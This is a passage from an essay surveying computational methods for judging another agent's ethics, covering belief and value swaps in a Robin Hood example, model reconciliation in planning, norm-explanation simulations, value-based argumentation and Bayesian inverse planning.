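| Ranking | U | U | E | U | U | U |
| Beliefs and moral rules | E | E | U | U | E | E |
| Beliefs and ranking | E | U | E | U | U | E |
| Moral rules and ranking | U | E | E | U | U | E |
| Everything (fully informed) | E | E | E | U | E | E |

The easiest place to start is the bottom row, which gives the fully informed verdict. If that verdict is "unethical" and Robin's information is complete and correct, Little John's own standard forbids what he did. If it is "ethical", at least one difference between the two men accounts for the blind verdict, and Robin can look for the smallest swap that clears Little John. In the first three columns, that swap is a single component, and the verdict is "ethical" in exactly the four rows that include it.

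Swapping one component at a time fails in the fifth column. Suppose Little John believes that Peter has a sick daughter, which Robin doesn't know, and holds that it is moral to help a family with a sick child even if it has money. Robin thinks that only poverty matters. If Robin borrows only the belief, a gift to Peter is still not moral under his own rules, because Peter is rich. If he borrows only the rule, it doesn't apply, because he doesn't believe that anyone in Peter's house is ill. All three single swaps return "unethical", as they do when an agent breaches his own principles, so a judge who stopped there would wrongly accuse Little John of a breach. Robin has to swap in both Little John's beliefs and his moral rules to judge the gift ethical.

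In the sixth column, Robin can go wrong by stopping after he swaps the beliefs. Little John believes that Peter is poor, and he also thinks it moral to give to friends, rich or poor. Robin re-judges the act using Little John's beliefs, gets "ethical", and concludes that they disagree only about Peter's finances. He shows Little John proof that Peter is rich, but Little John gives Peter more money anyway because Peter is his friend.

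Working backwards from the fully informed judgement does not help in this case. If Robin restores his own beliefs but keeps Little John's moral rules, or the reverse, the verdict stays "ethical", so neither the beliefs nor the rules appear to make a difference. The gift becomes unethical again only if he restores both.

With the blind verdict fixed at "unethical", the other seven verdicts can come out in 128 ways, many of which the table leaves out. In some of them, an extra swap reverses the effect of an earlier one. For example, Little John may believe that Peter is poor and also hold that giving away the band's money is immoral, whoever receives it. He gives Peter some of it anyway. Robin judges the gift ethical when he uses Little John's beliefs with his own moral rules, but unethical when he uses Little John's moral rules as well. A judge who stopped at the first favourable verdict would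 miss that Little John did something he himself considers wrong.

Some combinations of beliefs and principles also match nobody in the story. For example, nobody holds Little John's rule about sick children together with Robin's ignorance of Peter's daughter. The run is still informative, but only about what would follow from that combination. It also can't distinguish a false belief from a missing one, because the rule fails to apply whether Robin believes the girl is well or has never heard of her.

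### Finding the smallest difference that matters

Swapping whole components is crude because it can replace more beliefs or rules than necessary. Little John and Robin disagree about both Peter and Paul, but Robin needs to adopt only Little John's belief about Peter to clear Little John. Robin would then think both men poor, so a gift to either would be rightful. A finer method would search through individual beliefs and rules for the few that change the verdict.

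Researchers in AI planning have developed such a method for a related problem. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) consider a person who watches a robot carry out a plan and can't see why it is a good one. The plan is the best available in the robot's model of its task, but not in the model the person attributes to the robot. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model that makes the plan the best available there too. They call finding these corrections the model reconciliation problem.

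One example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. To carry a block somewhere else, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves, and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know this expects the robot to move without tucking its arm. Telling them only that it has to tuck its arm before moving is enough to make sense of the plan.

In the formal version, a model M contains the starting facts, the goal, and each action's cost, preconditions and effects. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model R, so C(π, R) = C*(R). In the human's model H, the same plan costs more than C*(H). An explanation changes H into a new model H′ in which C(π, H′) = C*(H′), and every change must bring H closer to R.

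The search works as follows:

1. Write each model as a set of small statements, such as "moving has the precondition that the arm is tucked" or "the block starts at location 1".
2. Begin with the human's model and an empty explanation.
3. Take the candidate model with the fewest changes so far, and use a planner to check whether the robot's plan is optimal in it. If it is, return the changes.
4. Otherwise, create new candidates from it. Each one either adds a single statement found only in the robot's model or removes a single statement that the robot's model lacks. Return to step 3.

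The search tries smaller sets of changes first, so it returns an explanation with the fewest possible changes. To save time, it prioritizes changes that involve actions in the robot's plan or in the plan a person with the candidate model would expect.

A smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose someone knows that the Fetch must tuck its arm, and then learns that it must also crouch. She doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the body, so she expects a separate crouch, and the robot's plan looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues define a second kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever other true facts the person learns about the robot's model. For the Fetch, this explanation is that moving requires a crouch and that tucking the arm produces one. To find such explanations, the program starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest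 set of differences from the person's model that it can safely leave unmentioned.

The case where Little John breaks his rule about the band's money is unstable in the same way. The explanation "He thought Peter was poor" makes the gift acceptable to Robin only until Robin hears about the rule. In the original case, this explanation is stable. If Robin learns that Little John also thinks Paul is rich, the gift to Paul no longer counts as rightful, but the gift to Peter still does.

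Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on four problems in each of three standard planning domains. They made the human's model by deleting random preconditions and effects from the robot's.

| Planning domain | Differences between the models | Smallest explanation | Smallest stable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2–3 changes, found in 12–127 seconds | 3–5 changes, found in 305–1,101 seconds |
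| Rover | 10 | 1–2 changes, found in 13–105 seconds | 1–2 changes, found in 2,018–3,801 seconds |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 changes, found in 71–100 seconds | 4–5 changes, found in 9–14 seconds |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, most of the differences had nothing to do with why the plan looked strange, but in Logistics nearly all of them contributed. This suggests that in moral cases, too, we can't assume a puzzling act has a single cause.

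The search time also rises steeply with the number of differences. In a further BlocksWorld test, finding a smallest explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022) shows that the problem itself is hard. To decide whether an explanation of a given size exists, a program has to find a set of changes under which every more efficient plan fails. This problem is among the hardest in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder than the better-known class NP. Robin needs only eight runs for his three components, but if he split them into ten differences, he would have 1,024 combinations to consider.

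### How far the comparison with planning goes

Model reconciliation and Robin's swaps are both searches for what an observer would have to change for an act to make sense. In planning, the acting agent usually does the search, because it knows its own model and wants the observer to understand, whereas in the ethical case the judge does it. The most important difference is that model reconciliation assumes the plan is optimal in the robot's own model. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* points out that an explanation therefore always exists, because the robot can give the observer the entire difference between the two models. There is no such guarantee in moral cases. If Little John has breached his own standard, even a complete account of his beliefs and principles will not make the gift rightful.

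The case where either difference is enough has a close counterpart in planning. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) shows that a problem may have several smallest explanations, and its algorithm breaks ties at random. Applied to Little John, such a search might return only that he thought Peter was poor, or only that he believes in giving to friends. Either answer would make the gift acceptable, but it would give only half of his reasons. If Robin wants to change what Little John does next, he needs every smallest explanation.

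Most of this research concerns facts about actions, but the method may also be able to handle values. The formal model already includes goals and costs, so the robot and the observer can differ on those. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) notes that preferences and optimisation criteria could also count as part of the model. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2021) extends the method beyond planning to knowledge bases written in logic, which are closer to the moral rules in the Robin Hood program.

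But people can reconcile their models of what an agent values without coming to share those values. In planning, the human's model describes the robot. If the robot corrects the goal in that model, the person learns what the robot is trying to do without having to adopt that goal. Similarly, Robin can learn that Little John puts friends first, see that the gift follows from that, and still think Little John should have given to Paul.

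People seem comfortable with explanations of this kind. Sreedharan and colleagues tested them in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where a robot and its human commander had different maps of a damaged building. In one experiment, participants played the robot and justified its route by marking corrections on the commander's map. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) reports that participants tended to give all the differences between the maps, and moved towards the smallest explanation when told to use as little information as possible. So a person who volunteers a long account of their circumstances may just not have searched for the shortest one, and may not be hiding a weak reason among irrelevant ones.

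*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need to make a plan optimal. In hybrid systems, which combine discrete choices with continuous quantities such as fuel or temperature, finding an optimal plan is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it in every case. The same question arises for ethical judgement. Since Ar contains only the top-ranked acts, Robin needs a lot of information to show that the gift to Peter belongs there. He would need less if he asked only whether the gift was permissible, and it already was by the fifth principle of his own ranking.

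### What re-judging takes for granted

The swaps work only if the two agents describe morality in the same terms. Cointe and colleagues assume a common ontology, which is a shared list of value names and a shared scale from moral to immoral. The agents may still disagree about what a value involves. According to one agent's stored information in the French article's simulated stock market, buying shares in a nuclear power producer supports one part of the value "environment" (fighting climate change) and goes against another (promoting renewable energy). Another agent might accept only one of those links. Both agents would list "environment" among their values, but swapping their moral knowledge would still reveal the disagreement.

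A value missing from the list causes more trouble. Suppose Little John gave to Peter out of loyalty, but the shared ontology has no entry for loyalty. Robin can't store the value, so he can't swap it in. All eight runs return "unethical", and Little John appears to have breached his own standard, when Robin only lacks a word for loyalty. Cointe and colleagues leave agents with different ontologies to future work.

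The 2016 paper is also inconsistent about when a judgement counts as fully informed. Its main text requires knowledge of all the judged agent's internal states and knowledge bases. A footnote says that a theory-of-right-aware judgement is already fully informed if the situation and the theory of the good are "shared". If "shared" means that the judged agent has passed this information on, the two statements roughly agree. But it could also mean that the two agents happen to have the same beliefs and moral rules. In that case, Robin would be fully informed as soon as he learned Little John's ranking, even if he did not know that they agreed on everything else. The 2017 and 2018 versions repeat the footnote.

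This ambiguity matters in practice. If the agents agree on the first two components, swapping only the ranking gives the same verdict as swapping all three. A judge that merely assumes they agree will reach that verdict even if they don't, and may then accuse the other agent of breaching a standard it never held. It seems safer to call a judgement fully informed only when the judge has obtained all three components, even those that turn out to match its own.

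The paper leaves how to obtain the other agent's beliefs and principles outside its scope, but mentions common knowledge, direct communication and inference as possibilities. Early research on model reconciliation likewise assumed that the robot knew the human's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that assist people, since spelling out everything one believes is cumbersome. In its system, a language model instead predicts how the person's model differs from the robot's, using the person's question and the robot's own data.

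A judge who is unsure what the other agent believes or values can also consider several possible models of that agent. To evaluate explanations, Sreedharan and colleagues list the models that the human might have, give each a probability, and add up the probabilities of those for which an explanation works. Robin could do the same with verdicts. If he thinks that he and Little John otherwise agree, and that there is a 0.7 chance Little John believed Peter was poor, then there is a 0.7 chance that the gift was right by the standard they share. If every model led to the same verdict, his uncertainty wouldn't matter. Here the models lead to different verdicts, so Robin has to ask Little John what he believed or watch what he does next.

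## Asking the agent for its circumstances and reasons

Robin could ask Little John to explain the gift. If Little John replies that he thought Peter was poor, Robin can judge the gift again in light of that belief, provided the reply is true. Little John might also say which rule he followed, or what he hoped to achieve and why it mattered more to him than helping Paul. A fuller answer lets Robin distinguish between more possible causes, but it requires Little John to give up more privacy and gives him more chances to mislead Robin or to be wrong about himself.

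### Revealing the circumstances

Suppose Alice's phone rings during a meeting and she answers it. Her colleagues scowl until she tells them that her sick father was calling. *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce a framework called Poros. In Poros, an agent that breaks a norm reveals its circumstances, and observers consider what they would have done in its place.

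In their simulation, each person has a software agent that either rings the phone or keeps it silent. The agents start with simple norms about places and callers. They ignore calls in meetings and libraries, and answer them at home, at parties and in the emergency room. They answer family, friends and coworkers, but answer strangers only if the call is urgent. An urgent call from Alice's father during a meeting therefore puts two norms in conflict. If Alice's agent lets the phone ring, it tells the people nearby who is calling and how urgent the call is. It also tells the caller where Alice is and who is with her. The agents of the caller and the people nearby then each work out whether they would have done the same, and sanction Alice's agent accordingly.

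Ajmeri and colleagues compared three types of agent:

- Fixed agents follow the starting norms, toss a coin when two norms conflict, and sanction anyone who seems to break one.
- Sanctioning agents learn from the sanctions they receive how to resolve conflicts between norms, but still sanction others by the starting norms.
- Poros agents also learn from experience, but they reveal their own circumstances and consider other agents' circumstances before sanctioning them.

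Each simulation had either 1,000 or 250 agents and ran for 3,000 steps. The researchers tested each population with a few large circles of family, friends and coworkers, and with many small ones. They measured social cohesion, which is the proportion of agents that perceive an act as complying with the norms, and social experience, which combines the payoffs to the person called, the caller and the people nearby. Pragmatic agents weighted all payoffs equally, considerate agents gave their neighbours' payoffs more weight than their own, and selfish agents gave their own a very large weight.

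| Society | Agent type | Social experience | Social cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Fixed | 0.53 to 0.56 | 52.1–52.7% |
| Pragmatic | Sanctioning | 1.11 to 1.22 | 61.2–63.7% |
| Pragmatic | Poros | 2.14 to 2.19 | 82.0–83.2% |
| Considerate | Sanctioning | −0.33 | 41.3% |
| Considerate | Poros | −0.14 | 48.4% |
| Selfish | Sanctioning | 1.22 | 63.5% |
| Selfish | Poros | 2.13 | 82.0% |

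The learning agents needed about 1,000 steps before they did better than the Fixed agents. Considerate agents did badly because they ignored calls they should have answered.

The gain in social experience is partly a result of the scoring. In the Fixed and Sanctioning societies, a neighbour in a meeting loses 1 point whenever someone answers a ringing phone. In the Poros society, the same neighbour gains 1 point if it would have answered too. People probably mind an interruption less once they have excused it, but the simulation assumes this and doesn't test it. Cohesion is a better guide because it counts judgements rather than payoffs, although the payoffs also affect what the agents learn to do.

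A neighbour who hears about Alice's father can discover only a difference in how the two of them assess the situation, as Robin could when he borrowed only Little John's beliefs. Her colleague Charlie may think that nobody should take any call in a meeting, however urgent. If Alice disagrees, hearing about her father won't resolve that clash of values. He also can't tell whether she disagrees or shares his view and broke her own rule.

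Poros agents reveal what their circumstances were, which in the simulation is also what they believed. Outside the simulation, an agent can be mistaken about its circumstances. If Alice thought her father was calling because he was having a heart attack, but he was calling about a crossword, Charlie needs to hear what she thought.

### Naming the rules behind an act

An agent can also say which norms led it to act. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) presents agents that store norms as if-then rules, such as "if the call is urgent, ring", and estimate how much reward each rule will bring. When a call comes in, an agent combines the estimates for the rules that apply and picks the act with the highest expected value. It then gives the rules that favoured this act as its explanation.

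Suppose Alice's agent has three rules: ring for urgent calls, ring for family, and ignore calls in meetings. When her father makes an urgent call during a meeting, the rules about urgency and family together outweigh the one about meetings, so her agent lets the phone ring and cites those two rules as its reasons. Charlie's agent has no rule about family, so it weighs its own urgency rule against its meeting rule. If the urgency rule outweighs the meeting rule, Charlie's agent accepts the explanation. Otherwise it sanctions Alice's agent, which then adjusts its estimates.

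Agrawal and colleagues ran each simulation eight times for 10,000 steps. They compared Fixed agents with two kinds that evolve their own rules, only one of which gives and evaluates explanations. The mixed society is half pragmatic agents, a quarter selfish agents, which count only their own payoffs, and a quarter considerate agents, which count only other people's.

| Society | Cohesion without explanations | Cohesion with explanations | Experience without explanations | Experience with explanations |
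|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 55.65% | 88.81% | 1.21 | 1.94 |
| Selfish | 49.20% | 68.46% | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| Considerate | 69.72% | 77.48% | 0.97 | 1.93 |
| Mixed | 57.55% | 77.69% | 1.12 | 1.76 |

Fixed agents reached a cohesion of about 27% and a social experience of just under 0.7 in every society.

In the pragmatic society, the agents that gave explanations settled on ringing for every call, even a casual call from a stranger in a library. Those that gave none settled on narrower rules, such as ringing for urgent calls or for people they know. Giving explanations therefore did not necessarily make the agents behave better. A listener accepts an explanation if it would have done the same thing, so agents excuse any habit they all share. Agrawal and colleagues observe this in the selfish society, where neighbours accept selfish acts because they would have acted selfishly too. An accepted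 explanation shows that the speaker and listener agree, but they may agree on something bad.

Charlie can still learn more from Alice's rules than from her circumstances alone. If she cites a rule he doesn't hold, they may differ in their theory of the good. If he holds every rule she cites but would still have ignored the call, they probably differ in how much weight they give the rules, which is closer to a difference in the theory of the right.

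But the explanation leaves out the weights. Suppose the weights simply add up, and Charlie gives 3 to urgency and 5 to meetings, so he would have ignored the call. If Alice gives 3 to urgency, 3 to family and 5 to meetings, she agrees with Charlie about an urgent call from a friend, and they differ only on the rule about family. If she gives 6 to urgency, 1 to family and 5 to meetings, they disagree about every urgent call in a meeting, but her agent still cites the same two rules.

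### Fitting the reasons to the listener

Explanations can also reveal more than the listener needs. In an example from *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024), Alice wears a mask to the office and sees that Bella isn't wearing one. Bella isn't wearing one because the office is safe and masks give her eczema. Both women care about health, and the safety of the office is enough to satisfy Alice, so Bella gives only that reason.

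The Exanna framework automates the choice of which facts to include in a rationale. An agent starts from the rules behind its act and removes any private fact that relates neither to its own values nor to the listener's. The listener adds the remaining facts to its beliefs, decides what it would have done, and accepts the rationale if that matches what the agent did.

Tzeng and colleagues simulated 200 agents that moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic. Half valued only health and half only freedom. The simulation compared three societies, each run ten times for 30,000 steps. In one, agents shared everything; in another, they shared their decision rules; and in the third, they used Exanna. Exanna agents kept back 25% of their private information, while the others kept back almost none. Listeners accepted 60% of rationales in the Exanna society and 58%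 in each of the others. Social experience was 0.70 with Exanna, 0.59 when agents shared everything and 0.62 when they shared their rules.

The effect on acceptance is "large" by the paper's statistical measure, which compares it with the variation between runs, but a gain of two percentage points is small. The paper also reports identical effect sizes for acceptance and social experience, which looks like a copying error.

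Exanna agents also departed slightly further from their own goals, which the 2024 paper describes as greater flexibility. Tzeng (2023) had predicted in *Human Centricity and Norm Awareness in Cognitive Systems*, slides on the same work, that they would stick to their goals more closely than the other agents. She reported an adherence of 0.885 for Exanna agents, 0.901 for agents that shared everything and 0.914 for agents that shared their rules. Only the difference between Exanna agents and those that shared their rules was statistically significant. So some of the extra harmony seems to come from agents giving way rather than from listeners finding their reasons more convincing.

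Exanna's agents already know what everyone else values, so a judge can't use it to discover that a verdict came from a difference in values. A rationale can also mislead a judge by leaving out reasons. Alice now thinks that Bella goes without a mask because the office is safe, and will expect her to wear one if the risk rises. Bella's rationale was true, and Alice was right to accept it, but it left out her eczema, which may lead her to refuse a mask even then.

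### Questioning each step of the reasoning

To find the exact point of disagreement, a judge has to be able to question each step of the agent's reasoning separately. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, provide a scheme for this. An argument for an act has five parts:

- R, the circumstances in which the agent acts
- A, the act
- S, the new circumstances that the act brings about
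- G, the goal, which is the part of S that the agent wants
- V, the value that makes the goal worth pursuing

The argument holds only if circumstances R obtain, doing action A in R leads to situation S, goal G is achieved in S, and G promotes value V. Atkinson and colleagues developed the scheme for debates about what to do, but they see no need to treat justifying a past act differently.

They separate goals from values because the question "What was it for?" can have several answers. Suppose someone in Liverpool catches the 1.30 train to London to say goodbye to a friend who is moving to Australia. If the point was to be in London, a critic can suggest driving. If it was to see the friend, the two could have met at Heathrow. If it was to honour the friendship, a phone call and an apology might have been enough.

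The scheme comes with critical questions that an opponent can ask. The 2006 paper lists sixteen, and *Value-based Argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) includes a seventeenth about what other agents might do. The questions fall roughly into three groups.

| What the question challenges | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| Facts | Are the circumstances as the agent believes? Are such circumstances possible? Is the act possible? |
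| Consequences | Does the act have the consequences claimed? Do they include the goal? Are they possible? Can anyone achieve the goal? Could other agents' acts lead to a different result? Would another act have the same consequences? Would another act achieve the same goal? |
| Values | Does the goal promote the value claimed? Is the value legitimate? Is there another way to promote it? Does the act have a side effect that sets it back? Does a side effect set back a different value? Does the act promote some other value? Does it rule out an act that would promote another value? |

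A disagreement about facts or consequences is usually about the situation assessment. If the parties disagree about whether a value is legitimate, they differ in their theory of the good. If they accept the same values but disagree about which should give way, they differ in their theory of the right. Some disagreements could fit more than one of these categories. For example, when Charlie complains of a side effect, he may mean that something happened that Alice denies, or that it mattered more than she thinks.

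Atkinson and colleagues group the questions differently, by what it would take to settle them. Questions about what is true need an investigation or a third party with authority on the matter. Questions about what is best need negotiation or a decision about whose preferences count. The rest concern representation (the language and logic the parties use) and can be settled by agreeing on terms. Atkinson and colleagues recommend dealing with facts and terms before arguing about preferences. *States, goals and values* extends the scheme to record cases where the parties agree on a goal but not on what would fulfil it. Oren's *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* adapts the approach to obligations and prohibitions, so that arguments can include violations of them.

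An example in the 2006 paper shows why it helps to deal with the facts early. Three agents who share the same values discuss how to treat a patient at risk of blood clots. Kay proposes doing nothing, because it costs little. Someone who heard only this might think she puts money before safety, but she is assuming that the patient's platelets are not especially sticky. Jay knows that they are, and proposes aspirin. Kay then objects that the patient has a history of gastritis, so aspirin would cause dangerous acidity unless a drug to suppress stomach acid is available. The third agent, El, knows that it is. Each agent has a fact that the others lack, and they can settle the dispute by pooling what they know.

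### When an objection fails to persuade

Other disputes continue after everyone agrees on the facts. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the example of taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides accept that the policies would have these effects and consider both equality and enterprise good, but they disagree about which matters more.

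To model such disputes, Bench-Capon extends the argumentation frameworks that Dung introduced in 1995. Dung's frameworks contain a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. We can accept an argument only if the arguments we accept answer every attack on it. An accepted argument always defeats whatever it attacks, but people don't reason this way about what to do. Sarah might accept that she can't afford a holiday if she buys a new car, and still keep her old car because she prefers the holiday.

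A value-based argumentation framework adds a set of values, a function that assigns to each argument the value it promotes, and a set of audiences, each of which orders the values from most to least important. Argument X defeats argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not prefer Y's value to X's. An attack therefore succeeds if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values.

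To find out what a particular audience should accept, we delete the failed attacks and accept every argument with no remaining attackers. We then remove the arguments that the accepted ones defeat, and repeat with what remains. This produces a single set of acceptable arguments, as long as no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments promoting the same value. Factual arguments promote the value of truth, which every audience must rank first. Otherwise an audience could dismiss a fact because it dislikes its implications.

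Suppose Charlie still objects to Alice's phone call after the meeting and asks her to justify it. Alice says that her father was ill and calling urgently, that by answering she was able to send him to hospital, that he got treatment in time, and that she acted out of care for her family. Charlie works through the critical questions:

1. Were the circumstances as she believed? Charlie suspects that the call was routine. Alice shows him a message her father sent that morning, and Charlie accepts that he was ill.
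2. Did answering have the consequences she claims? Her father did go to hospital, so Charlie accepts this too.
3. Would another act have achieved the same goal? Charlie suggests that she could have called back after the meeting. Alice points out that her father's battery was nearly flat, and Charlie drops the suggestion.
4. Is care for one's family a legitimate value? Charlie agrees that it is.
5. Did the act have a side effect that set back a different value? Charlie says that the call cut off a colleague in the middle of her presentation, which was disrespectful. Alice agrees. She thinks that family matters more than respect for colleagues, and Charlie thinks that at work it matters less.

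They disagree on the fifth question. Charlie's objection attacks Alice's argument, and the attack succeeds for Charlie but not for Alice. She can therefore accept both arguments and say that taking the call was disrespectful but right. Charlie now has good reason to think that Alice read the situation correctly and respects her colleagues, and that the two of them rank two shared values differently.

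Suppose the meeting had paused for coffee when the phone rang, and their colleague Dave points this out. His argument is factual, so it defeats Charlie's objection however Charlie ranks family and respect, and Alice's argument then stands for both of them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an argument objectively acceptable if every audience should accept it. Two people with different values can therefore sometimes agree that an act was right without settling which value matters more.

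Charlie may not know how Alice ranks her values. He could instead check whether any ranking would make her argument acceptable. If none would, a difference in ranking can't excuse her. This is much harder to compute than whether her argument is acceptable under a known ranking. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Charlie can try every ranking of two or three values, but ten values have more than 3.6 million rankings.

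### When to believe the answers

Alice could be lying about all of this, but none of the three simulations includes an agent that lies. Poros agents always reveal their true context, even though a convincing excuse protects them from sanctions. If they could lie, they would have a reason to describe every call as urgent.

False excuses could severely damage the credibility of honest agents. Suppose one in five of the calls people answer in meetings is urgent, and everyone with an urgent call says so. If a quarter of the people with casual calls also claim urgency, a claim of urgency is true only half the time, since 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5. If all of them claim it, the claim is true one time in five, which is the same as the share of calls that are urgent, so a listener learns nothing from it.

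Some lies do less damage. Ajmeri and colleagues imagine that Bob says his son is in hospital when the son is in drug rehabilitation. Most people would excuse Bob for taking a call from either place, so the lie protects his son's privacy without changing whether they excuse him. They suggest that agents could support such white lies, but leave the effects on norms and goals to future work.

Factual claims are the easiest to check, because other people may know the truth. In an example from *Arnor* (Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2017), a forerunner of Poros, Bob calls Alice after a car accident. His phone agent tells Alice's agent that the call is urgent, and Alice's agent passes the news on to Charlie and Dave. Charlie could check the story with Bob's agent, though Bob might also exaggerate to get through. Charlie has no one to ask in the same way about Alice's claim that she puts her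 family first.

Another check is to keep a record of what each side has said. Atkinson and colleagues wrote a program in which two people argue by making moves from a fixed list, such as stating or denying a consequence. The program displays each person's commitments, so each can see where the other's statements conflict. But a commitment is only a statement that the speaker must defend if challenged. It need not match what the speaker believes, so a consistent liar would never break the rules. They also found that uncooperative participants could stall a discussion without making an illegal move.

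Honest speakers may also leave out their real reasons because they want to persuade. People accept arguments that fit their own ranking of values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that a speaker may therefore be unable to use the arguments that convinced her. If Alice knows that Charlie puts work first, she might tell him that taking the call let her concentrate for the rest of the meeting. This may be true and may satisfy him, but it isn't why she took the call. A judge who wants to know why an agent acted should probably ask for its reasons before revealing which ones he would accept.

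An agent can also be sincere and wrong about itself. Artificial agents with explicit rules have an advantage because they can build an explanation from the same data that produced the act. In Agrawal and colleagues' simulation, the explanations are the rules that favoured ringing. People's explanations carry no comparable guarantee, and neither do those of language models, which a later section discusses.

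The connection between a decision and its explanation is less direct when a system learns how to decide and someone adds the explanations afterwards. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that assists an elderly person. The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the patient has refused medication. A decision tree uses these to score each of the robot's six possible acts on seven duties, including minimising harm to the patient and respecting the patient's autonomy. The robot then ranks the acts by a principle that a program learned from ethicists' judgements of example cases. The original robot could not explain its choices, because the knowledge behind them was only implicit. Liao and colleagues translate that knowledge into explicit arguments, and which arguments are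 accepted or defeated explains why the robot chose or rejected an act.

Such an explanation depends on the accuracy of both the translation and the robot's perceptions. If the patient didn't hear the reminder and the robot recorded a refusal, the robot will accurately report that it acted on a recorded refusal, even though the patient never refused. Liao and colleagues add a way to detect and handle inconsistencies in what the robot takes to be true. This would help if the robot also had evidence that the patient was asleep, but not if the false perception were consistent with everything else it had recorded.

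The values people report may also not be the ones they acted on. Atkinson and colleagues cite the philosopher John Searle, who argues that we usually form our preferences by reasoning about what to do, rather than having them beforehand. Alice may never have compared her family with her colleagues until Charlie asked. Her answer could then be a sincere decision about which matters more, made after the meeting, rather than a report of why she picked up the phone.

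Even true answers can reveal a good deal of private information. Agrawal and colleagues compared agents that cite rules with Poros agents, which reveal every feature of their context. The rule-citing agents withheld 19.7% of those features on average, yet after 3,000 steps the two groups had almost the same cohesion, at 73.77% and 74.25%. So listeners may not need everything that Poros agents tell them. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that an agent should weigh the privacy it would lose by explaining itself against the sanction it would face for staying silent. *Arnor* makes the choice depend on the user's attitude to privacy. Tzeng and colleagues add that some facts are more sensitive than others, which Exanna doesn't yet take into account.

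If agents are free to keep quiet, however, their silence is hard to interpret. Alice may refuse to explain the call because her father's illness is private or because she has no good excuse. If most people with a good excuse offer it, Charlie will tend to assume she has none, and Alice will feel pressure to disclose something that is none of his business. He might do better to stop asking and notice which calls she answers in the next few meetings.

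## Inferring beliefs and values from further behaviour

If Charlie stops asking Alice for her reasons, he can watch which calls she answers in later meetings. Another urgent call from her father would tell him little, because she might answer it either because it is urgent or because it is from family. A casual call from her sister, or an urgent call from a stranger, would help him tell which reason matters to her. He can watch her even if she lies or refuses to explain herself. Boissier and colleagues argue that agents have to judge each other's ethics by observation, because they cannot assume they will always be able to communicate.

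Charlie can infer Alice's values from her acts only if he assumes something about how her values lead to her acts. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that her behaviour is compatible with any goal without such an assumption. The usual assumption is that she acts roughly rationally.

### Bayesian inverse planning

A planner starts from beliefs and desires and works out what to do. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe modelled how people understand one another as the same process run backwards. The observer takes these steps:

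1. List the combinations of beliefs B and desires D that the agent might have, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each combination, work out how an agent with those beliefs and desires would plan, and so how likely it would be to do the observed act A.
3. Multiply each prior by that likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, P(B, D | A) is proportional to P(A | B, D) × P(B, D).

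"Roughly rational" here means that the agent chooses an act with probability proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the utility it expects from the act and β measures how reliably it picks the better option. If Little John expects 1.4 more utility from giving than from keeping his money, he gives with a probability of 0.5 when β is 0, 0.67 when β is 0.5, 0.8 when β is 1, and 0.94 when β is 2.

### The food-truck experiments

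Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people infer beliefs and desires together from someone's actions. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and that he expected to find a Mexican truck, although none appears in the scene.

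The model reproduces this inference by computing what the student can see from each position, how that changes his beliefs, and which route he would then take. Each step takes him a little effort, so he wouldn't walk around the building unless he hoped for something better.

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations of such walks and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the hidden spot. In the second, 176 participants saw only the student's path and inferred where three food carts stood. They knew which carts he preferred, and that his two favourites might be closed. The table shows how closely the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones correlated with people's average judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

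| Model | What he likes | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement cues matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but only after the researchers fitted five separate weights to those ratings. The cues were the worst predictor of desire ratings. The model that left out false beliefs and the one that left out effort could hardly predict the belief ratings.

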